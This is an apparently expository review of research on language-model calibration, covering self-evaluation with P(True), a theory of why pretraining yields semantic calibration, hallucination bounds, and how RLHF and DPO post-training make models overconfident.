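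How much better a model is at judging factual answers than at giving them seems to depend on how often the fact appeared in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact. With more training, their ability to produce it usually caught up.

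Researchers found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time, but when the researchers gave it scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, about 87% of the answers it accepted would be right. That assumption is doubtful, because a model's own wrong scores are probably harder to reject than those the researchers supplied.

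Davidson and colleagues also found that the gap between judging answers and recalling facts was wider in smaller versions of the commercial models, although these were worse at judging than the large versions. A large advantage for judging can therefore be a sign that a model is bad at recalling facts, and the advantage needn't keep growing as models improve.

### Yes-or-no judgments in current models

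The most detailed recent test of this kind of self-evaluation is from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, who work at Amazon. They let a post-trained model answer a question and then asked it whether the answer was correct, with instructions to reply only "Yes" or "No". There were no solved examples. The confidence is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two permitted replies:

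$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} .$$

The division matters because some models assign part of their probability to other words, and that amount varies between questions. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, using the share instead of the plain probability of "Yes" raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78. For Qwen3 30B, it made almost no difference.

Xie and colleagues tested five open models. On the two tasks that also appear in the 2022 study, the results were:

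| Model | GSM8K accuracy | AUROC | ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 92.5% | 0.773 | 0.069 | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.4% | 0.787 | 0.026 | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.1% | 0.686 | 0.121 | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.9% | 0.801 | 0.045 | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.4% | 0.734 | 0.137 | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 |

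All five models could rank their answers fairly well, and within the Qwen and Gemma families the larger model did better on both tasks. Their calibration was much worse. The low ECEs on GSM8K are mostly due to high accuracy, since a model that is right 96.4% of the time and always certain has an ECE of only 0.036. On TriviaQA, where errors are common, Gemma 3 4B would have an ECE of 0.466 if it were always certain, and its actual ECE of 0.411 is only slightly better.

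Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups to see what was wrong. The table shows six of these groups for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, before and after the further training described below.

| Group, from least to most confident | Original confidence | Original accuracy | Confidence after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 16.5% | 0.119 | 5.3% |
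| 3 | 0.234 | 23.9% | 0.228 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 0.977 | 34.3% | 0.312 | 23.3% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 45.4% | 0.457 | 44.0% |
| 7 | 1.000 | 73.8% | 0.784 | 81.3% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 94.3% | 0.938 | 97.6% |

Across the ten groups of answers, ordered by confidence, the original model's confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1, while its accuracy rises gradually. Its confidence is too low for the least confident answers and far too high for the middle groups. In six of the groups, average confidence rounds to 1.000, although accuracy ranges from 45% to 94%. The AUROC is still good because even tiny differences in confidence, such as between 0.9999 and 0.99999, count toward it.

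Answers in the seven groups with an average confidence above 0.5 were right about 69% of the time, compared with 54% for all answers. Keeping only answers above a 0.5 cut-off therefore improves this model's accuracy, but about 31% of the answers kept are still wrong.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways, using the same questions for each. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to reproduce correct answers it had sampled earlier and to give the right verdicts on a mix of its correct and incorrect answers. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908 and cut the ECE from 0.255 to 0.050. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.897 and the ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.030. Answers in the five TriviaQA groups with an average confidence above 0.5 were now correct 86% of the time.

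The other two methods were GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and correct verdicts, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response to another. Both left the model with very sharp confidence, with ECEs on TriviaQA of 0.191 for GRPO and 0.172 for DPO. For GRPO, the reward may explain this. If the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right, a model that thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by always replying "Yes".

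The results for GRPO and DPO are less clear-cut than Xie and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Both did much worse than supervised fine-tuning, but compared with the original model, they lowered the average ECE over the paper's seven tasks (from 0.163 to 0.135 for GRPO and 0.117 for DPO), which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Average AUROC barely changed with GRPO and fell from 0.806 to 0.785 with DPO. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the success of supervised fine-tuning shows only that a model can learn to judge its answers to familiar kinds of question.

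Better calibration made the model's confidence easier to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of TriviaQA questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased them from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could choose how cautious the system should be. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking them up.

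Self-evaluation can't be expected to work equally well for all kinds of error. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models judge options they had chosen, rather than answers they had written. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, asking Qwen 2.5 7B whether its choice was true gave an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for confidence based on the option's average token probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and two of the five models did clearly worse when asked to check themselves.

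A model may catch a mistake in its reasoning when it rechecks an answer, but if it has learned a misconception from human writing, it will probably judge the wrong answer correct again. Kadavath and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish between what is true and what people say is true.

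## Why would training on next-word prediction produce calibrated confidence?

Base models get no reward for accurate confidence during training, so their good calibration on multiple-choice questions needs an explanation.

In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss, called cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. If an answer is a single token, such as "(B)", and it follows a certain kind of text 70% of the time, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives that token a probability of 0.7.

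But a model can be calibrated on each token without being calibrated on whole answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. Trigram models are naturally calibrated on each token, yet they mostly produce gibberish. A model that reproduced the distribution of text perfectly would also be calibrated on whole answers, but no real model does that. This doesn't explain why imperfect models, which get many answers wrong, still assign about the right probability to being right.

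### Grouping replies by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed a solution in November 2025. Their theory starts with a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and a reply $s$ and assigns the reply to a group. For the question about France, $B$ could put "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in one group, and every way of saying Rome in another. Semantic confidence is the total probability of the replies in the most probable group.

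The model is semantically calibrated if its most probable answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, and likewise for every other value.

The mathematics works just as well if $B$ groups replies by length or first letter instead of by meaning. A model can be calibrated under one grouping and miscalibrated under another, so the theory has to explain which groupings produce calibration and why grouping by meaning is often one of them.

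Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only for the model's top answer. They don't expect the probabilities of all the other answers to be calibrated too, because a whole distribution can be wrong in too many ways for training to correct them all.

### Why training should close the gap between confidence and accuracy

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by applying a simple rule whenever its semantic confidence is 0.7. The rule cuts the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by a seventh and raises the probability of everything else by a third, which brings the model's confidence on these questions down to 0.6.

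On the 60% of questions where the favoured answer is right, the loss rises by $\ln(7/6)$, or 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.288. The average loss therefore falls by about 0.023. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should already include such an easy improvement.

The same reasoning works for any confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$. If the model multiplies the probability of every reply in its top group by $e^t$ and rescales so that everything still sums to 1, its average loss changes by

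$$\ln\bigl(1 - q + q e^{t}\bigr) - a t .$$

At $t = 0$ the slope of this expression is $q - a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in $t$ in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex, no value of $t$ lowers the loss.

A model is *locally loss-optimal* with respect to a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its average loss on the test questions. In their main theorem, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated under a grouping $B$ exactly when it is locally loss-optimal with respect to adjustments of this kind, where $t$ can differ for each level of confidence. The theorem holds for any model, any grouping and any distribution of questions. It is useful because local optimality is a modest requirement. A model can be ignorant of most facts and still meet it, as long as turning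 its confidence up or down would not lower its loss.

They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally optimal. However, the extra loss shrinks much faster than the gap. In the example, a gap of ten percentage points adds 0.023 to the loss, but a gap of one point would add only about 0.0002. We should therefore expect training to remove large errors in confidence and perhaps to leave small ones.

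### Why the model has to anticipate its own answer

To follow the rule in the example, the model would need an internal estimate of its semantic confidence of 0.7, which it never writes down. Because it produces its reply one token at a time, it would have to adjust even the first token's probability according to the answer that token is likely to lead to.

Nakkiran and colleagues work out the adjustment exactly. The model has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

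$$1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g ,$$

where $g$ is the probability that a reply continuing with that token will end up giving the favoured answer, and then rescale. In the example, $e^t$ is 0.643. Suppose the model's reply to the question about France can start with "Paris", "It's" or "Rome", and that replies starting with "It's" go on to name Paris half the time:

| First word | Probability | Chance of ending in Paris ($g$) | Multiplier | New probability |
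|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.429 |
| It's | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.438 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

After "It's", the same formula lowers the chance that "Paris" comes next from 0.50 to 0.39. Together, these changes reduce the total probability of Paris from 0.7 to 0.6.

The model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate $g$, which requires a prediction about its own reply but not knowledge of the correct answer. For a question about a capital city, the prediction is easy because the model has more or less settled on a city before it phrases the sentence. For a problem that takes ten steps of arithmetic, it may be unable to predict at the first word which number it will reach.

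The theory's central claim is therefore that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Only one link in this argument has a complete proof, the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that after pretraining, no adjustment that is easy for the model to learn would reduce its loss. The closest theorem, from earlier work on neural networks, shows roughly that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would improve the best network among slightly larger ones. Actual pretraining might not find the best network.

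The step from predicting one's own answers to making the adjustments also has only partial support. The formula above shows that a model that represents $g$ needs just a small extra circuit to adjust its probabilities, but training won't necessarily produce that circuit.

Strictly, the argument applies only to a model tested on the same distribution it was trained on, and a set of trivia questions, for example, has a different distribution from the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each ordinary set of questions. To be calibrated on several sets at once, the model must also be able to tell them apart, which is easy when one contains trivia and another contains mathematics.

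One point in favour of the assumption about pretraining is that it could explain why image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident when base language models are not. Developers of language models watch the test loss closely and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training while the test loss rises. Such a classifier is no longer locally optimal, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to be calibrated.

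### Testing the predictions

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models post-trained with a different loss, or for models that reason before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations to check this. They used base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics) and SimpleQA (deliberately difficult factual questions). Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a *chain of thought* (written-out reasoning followed by an answer). They used chains of thought only on the mathematics sets.

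They sampled 50 replies to each question and reduced each reply to a short answer. For mathematics, they did this mostly by simple text matching. Fifty samples estimate semantic confidence fairly well, with a standard error of about 0.065 if the true value is 0.7.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four sets, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration was similar whether they answered in single words or in sentences, which can be worded in many more ways. The theory predicts this if a model determines its answer before its wording.

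More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size. The result for base models still agrees with the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers, whether or not they are right. A small model that knows few facts can be calibrated if its answers to unfamiliar questions vary by the right amount.

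Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The next section covers which kinds of post-training cause this, using three versions of Mistral 7B.

### How chain of thought makes base models underconfident

Base models were calibrated on both mathematics sets when they answered at once, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. Mathematics itself can't be the cause, since the models and problems were the same in both cases. The underconfidence may seem odd, because reasoning makes models more accurate.

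Underconfidence arises because the score applies to the most common answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times and reaches the right answer, 42, in 20 attempts. In the other 30, various slips lead it to a dozen different numbers, none of them more than five times. The most common answer is 42, so the model gets the question right with a semantic confidence of only 0.4. If most questions go this way, the model's accuracy is close to 100% and its average confidence is far lower. Nakkiran and colleagues report this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality.

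In this example, a reply picked at random is right 40% of the time, so 0.4 is a good estimate for a single reply. It is too low only for the result of the vote. Someone who samples one reply should therefore draw a different conclusion from the same level of agreement than someone who samples 50 and takes the most common answer.

Training could in theory remove this gap by making 42 more probable from the start. But the model would have to identify which opening words are likely to lead to 42 before doing the arithmetic, and it usually can't. Chain of thought is useful for problems the model can't answer immediately, and these are the problems on which it can't predict its own answer in advance.

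Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, so reasoning does not always lead to underconfidence. A weak plurality is usually right only if the errors are scattered, and they may not be. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model with and without a reasoning chain, using almost 75,000 samples from five benchmarks, and reports that reasoning makes wrong replies tend to agree with one another. If 40 of 50 replies give the same wrong answer, the model will be wrong with a semantic confidence of 0.8.

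It is less clear how much this concentration harms a vote in practice. Going from one sample to eight appeared to improve accuracy three times as much without reasoning as with it, but the paper doesn't claim to have established that the concentration harms voting. Its replacement measure pointed in the same direction with a p-value of 0.10, so a result at least this strong would occur about one time in ten if there were no effect.

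Agreement remains informative for models trained specifically to reason. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that it tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but stressed that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that agreement became more useful with more samples but was less useful than the models' stated confidence. Combining the two with only two samples worked better than using either alone with many samples.

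### Predicting calibration without knowing the right answers

If calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, researchers should be able to forecast calibration by measuring that ability. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of training that takes little compute because it keeps a model's original parameters fixed and adds a small number of new ones.

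They sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K question from a base model and reduced each reply to its final answer. They then trained a LoRA version of the same model to produce these answers directly from the question. If the model normally reasons first, the LoRA version has to guess the answer that reasoning would have reached. The LoRA model, or probe, learns to match the base model's answers whether they are right or wrong, so this test requires no answer key.

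To measure the probe's success on 2,000 held-out questions, they took its average loss and subtracted the part that no probe could avoid:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p_{\text{probe}}(b \mid x)\bigr] - H .$$

Here $b$ is an answer sampled from the base model, and $H$ is the base model's average semantic entropy. Even a perfect probe has a loss of $H$, because the base model gives different answers to the same question. A gap of zero therefore means the probe has learned the distribution exactly.

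The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in each of the three reply styles. Where the gap was small, the base model was well calibrated. Large gaps came with large calibration errors, and they occurred when the models reasoned and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This last case supports the theory especially well because it is an exception to the rule that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, and the probe identified it.

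The test is small, with 15 results from one family of models and one set of questions. Much of the pattern is a contrast between replies with and without reasoning, and other differences between the two styles might also explain that contrast. The probe would be more convincing if it could predict which models are miscalibrated among many that answer directly.

### Questions with several right answers

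In the theory, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches the answer that training text would give, which isn't always the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore wouldn't be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

Confidence can also be too low if a question has several right answers. Suppose when people recommend a drug for a headache, 60% name ibuprofen and 40% name acetaminophen. A model that reproduces these proportions is calibrated as a predictor of what people say, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6 even though both answers are right.

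*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so its confidence in that answer is 0.9. Asked to name any over-the-counter headache drug, it gives acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen 12 times. Again 18 of the 20 answers are right, but the model's confidence is only 0.3 in acetaminophen and 0.6 in ibuprofen.

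To measure the effect, they wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the kind of knowledge involved. These are the averages for the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B:

| Number of right answers | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | P(True) |
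|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 76.8% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.4% |

As the number of right answers increases, accuracy rises but agreement falls. On average, agreement is 3 points above accuracy when there is one right answer and 26 points below it when there are six. P(True), which doesn't divide probability among the right answers, hardly changes, but it is much too high throughout.

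Agreement also becomes worse at ranking answers when the number of right answers varies between questions, because low agreement can then mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has many right answers. Its AUROC was 0.80 on questions with one right answer and 0.75 on a mixture of all four kinds of question. It still did better than P(True), which fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

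More knowledgeable models have more trouble with questions that have several right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 percentage points for the 70B model but by only 6 for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model being able to name more of the right answers. All the models they tested were post-trained, but a base model that divides its probability among several right answers would have the same problem.

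They address this by adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled replies, including replies that disagree. The sum is high when the model gives substantial probability to a few answers and low when it spreads its probability over many unlikely ones. On the mixed questions, this raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. The sum describes the model's grasp of the question as a whole, so it can't show which answer to trust. A model that gave Paris 0.5 and Rome 0.4 would get a high score even though at least one of its answers must be wrong.

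### Why calibrated models still produce falsehoods

A base model trained only on error-free text could still produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove this for a simplified setting in which a model writes documents without a prompt. They use a different notion of calibration, which concerns the statements a model produces. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it gives a certain probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability.

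Their example is a post reporting that a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If the post isn't in the training data, a model can't tell from the rest of the data whether it is true. But people write many posts like it, so a model that predicts text well must assign some probability to new ones.

The Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, uses the number of times each fact appears in the training data to estimate how often new facts will come up. The probability that the next fact is new is close to the share of facts in the data that appeared exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, about half of future reports will describe lunches missing from the data.

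A calibrated model has to match this. If it repeated only the lunches it had seen, it would give them more probability than they have in real text, so about half of its lunch reports should describe lunches it hasn't seen. It has no way to distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from the vastly more numerous combinations of person, food, restaurant and day that didn't, so nearly all of its new reports will be false.

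Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound on the rate of *hallucinations*, meaning plausible but false statements. If a training set contains $n$ documents, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

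The hallucination rate must be at least 0.44 for a model with a miscalibration of 0.05 trained on a million documents, if half the facts are seen once and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. In general, the bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated, though impractical, model whose hallucination rate is no greater than the share of facts seen once.

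The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the world doesn't change, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala relax the last assumption somewhat, but acknowledge that real text might allow a lower rate. If some people eat the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the habit and guess correctly.

The argument also doesn't explain many familiar errors. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn rules that solve problems it has never seen. It doesn't account well for invented references to books and articles either, since most real publications appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent these references because they lack the capacity to remember so many titles.

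Hallucination isn't inevitable, despite the paper's title. A model that only repeated statements from error-free training data would never hallucinate, but it would predict new text poorly and, in this sense, be miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect post-training to reduce hallucinations but also to make models somewhat less calibrated.

The result is compatible with accurate confidence in individual answers. Asked what Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday, a base model might answer "a sandwich" in 20% of samples and name other dishes in the rest. If it is right on 20% of such questions, it is semantically calibrated, even though most of its answers are false. Its low confidence correctly indicates that the answer is a guess, but a user who sees only one fluent reply cannot tell.

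## What does post-training do to calibration?

Post-training often makes a model overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in a brief experiment in 2022, using assistants made from the same kind of base models as in the rest of their study and trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The assistants seemed very badly calibrated on three sets of questions.

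OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The base model had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO). OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions on average, so a drop in ability can't explain the change.

An ECE of 0.074 is large for a model as accurate as GPT-4. OpenAI's chart covers the probabilities of all four options, which usually lowers the ECE. If the ECE was calculated from those probabilities, a model that is completely certain of every answer has an ECE of half its error rate. GPT-4 got 86.4% of MMLU right, so complete certainty would give it an ECE of 0.068 on the full benchmark. Post-trained GPT-4 wasn't necessarily that certain, because OpenAI used only part of MMLU, which may have been harder, and doesn't report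 accuracy on that part.

### Repairing confidence with one temperature

Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their assistants' calibration with the temperature formula. Dividing a model's scores by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

They used $T = 2.5$. Suppose a model gives one option 0.95 and the other 0.05, which is odds of 19 to 1. Raising 19 to the power 1/2.5 gives about 3.25, so the new probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24. Other values change as follows when there are two options:

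| Original confidence | Confidence at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 |

The repair never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, AUROC also stays the same, because the repair keeps answers in the same order of confidence.

With four options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by top probability. A question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 has a higher top probability than one with 0.52, 0.48 and almost nothing on the other two, but at $T = 2.5$ their top probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.5.

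Researchers usually choose $T$ by trying values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss. The chosen value is only useful if it also works on new questions. In the 2022 experiment, one value of $T$ worked on all three sets of questions, so RLHF must have distorted the model's confidence in a similar way on each.

Kadavath and colleagues add that earlier tests of gender bias gave a similar result, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

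### Six open models before and after post-training

The early results don't separate the effects of training and the chat template. Post-trained models tend to start replies with words like "Sure", which could disturb the probabilities of the answer letters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for this on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters as the measure of confidence.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained, template |
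|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Post-training worsened calibration more than the template did. It raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. The template raised the ECE for all six models, although the increase for Qwen3 4B was only 0.002. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and a further 1.1 with the template.

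Post-training harmed calibration much more in some models than in others. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B roughly doubled, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose almost sevenfold. Gemma's accuracy improved by nearly nine points, but its Brier score worsened from 0.197 to 0.416, far above the 0.25 it would have gotten by always reporting a confidence of 0.5.

Larger models' calibration seems to suffer less, partly because they make fewer mistakes. When ECE is computed only on the chosen option, a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.421, so it was almost completely certain of every answer. Gemma 3 27B was wrong on only 25.5% and had an ECE of 0.245, so it was nearly as certain as the smaller model despite its much lower ECE. The two Llama models were much less extreme, with an ECE of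 about half their error rate.

Nakkiran and colleagues found something similar with semantic confidence. Among the overconfident configurations they tested, more accurate models had lower calibration errors mainly because they had less room to be overconfident.

The ECE figures published by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to cover only the chosen option, although their paper describes scoring all four. If all four were scored, a Gemma 3 4B that was completely certain on every question would have an ECE of about 0.21, half the published value.

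The test also appears to have only 285 questions, since fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which would fit five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than the table suggests, which could help explain why *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a much lower ECE for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. But the largest increases in ECE after post-training are far too big to be due to chance.

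The post-trained models were also worse calibrated than the base models when asked directly whether an answer was right. When they judged each of the four options separately, the average ECE of P(True) was 0.10 for the base models, 0.27 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.29 with it. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.65 with the template, which corresponds to an average P(True) of about 0.9 when only one in four of the proposed answers was right.

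The template's effect on P(True) was less consistent, lowering the ECE for three of the six models. The effect depends partly on whether the prompt presents an answer as the model's own (discussed in the section on ownership bias).

### Which kind of post-training does the damage?

Developers usually combine several training methods, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which method caused the overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B from successive stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, and the SFT model after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO).

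When the models answered questions in full sentences, the DPO version's semantic confidence was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the SFT version were both better calibrated. Since the DPO version had also gone through SFT, the DPO stage is the likely cause of the miscalibration.

The difference fits the theory that base models are calibrated because they minimise the loss on the next token. SFT uses the same loss on a smaller set of texts. DPO instead uses pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It compares the new model's probabilities $\pi$ with those of the starting model $\pi_0$:

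$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the training data contain each pair only once, widening the gap can always lower the loss further. The loss is not minimized when a reply's probability matches how often it is right.

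*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared. But DPO doesn't always make calibration worse. When Xie and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 4B, which was already post-trained and very overconfident, the average ECE fell.

SFT can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. One possible reason is that text written by another model is less varied than text written by people, so a model that imitates it learns to spread its probability less widely. Another is overtraining on a small set of examples, which could cause overconfidence as it does in image classifiers.

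The three versions of Mistral 7B are also only one small family, and the theory doesn't rule out good calibration after RLHF or DPO.

### Why training for reward can produce overconfidence

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Rome 0.4, and on questions like this its first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If the model answers Paris 60% of the time and Rome 40%, its average reward is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If it always answers Paris, its average reward is 0.6. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving its first choice, even though that answer is still wrong 40% of the time.

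RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the process from going all the way. If $p(a)$ is the starting probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, a standard result gives the best compromise:

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta} .$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, a calibrated model choosing between two answers would change like this:

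| Starting confidence (equal to accuracy) | Confidence after training for reward | The same at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.606 |
| 0.70 | 0.898 | 0.705 |
| 0.80 | 0.967 | 0.795 |
| 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.875 |

The model becomes overconfident at every level, and a single temperature almost restores its original calibration. In this example, the right temperature is 2.5 because the penalty is $\beta = 0.3$. A weaker penalty would need a higher temperature, about 5 for $\beta = 0.1$. Real RLHF is more complicated because the reward also depends on tone, length and helpfulness. The example can't prove that this happened to Anthropic's assistants, but it shows how one temperature could correct most of the miscalibration caused by training for reward.

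Xiao and colleagues attribute miscalibration to a similar process called *preference collapse*. According to the summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on one answer, even when others may also be correct. For example, if 70% of people prefer one of two good replies, a model that only maximises reward will give that reply every time. This concentration may then carry over to factual questions, where the alternatives reflect real doubt about which answer is correct.

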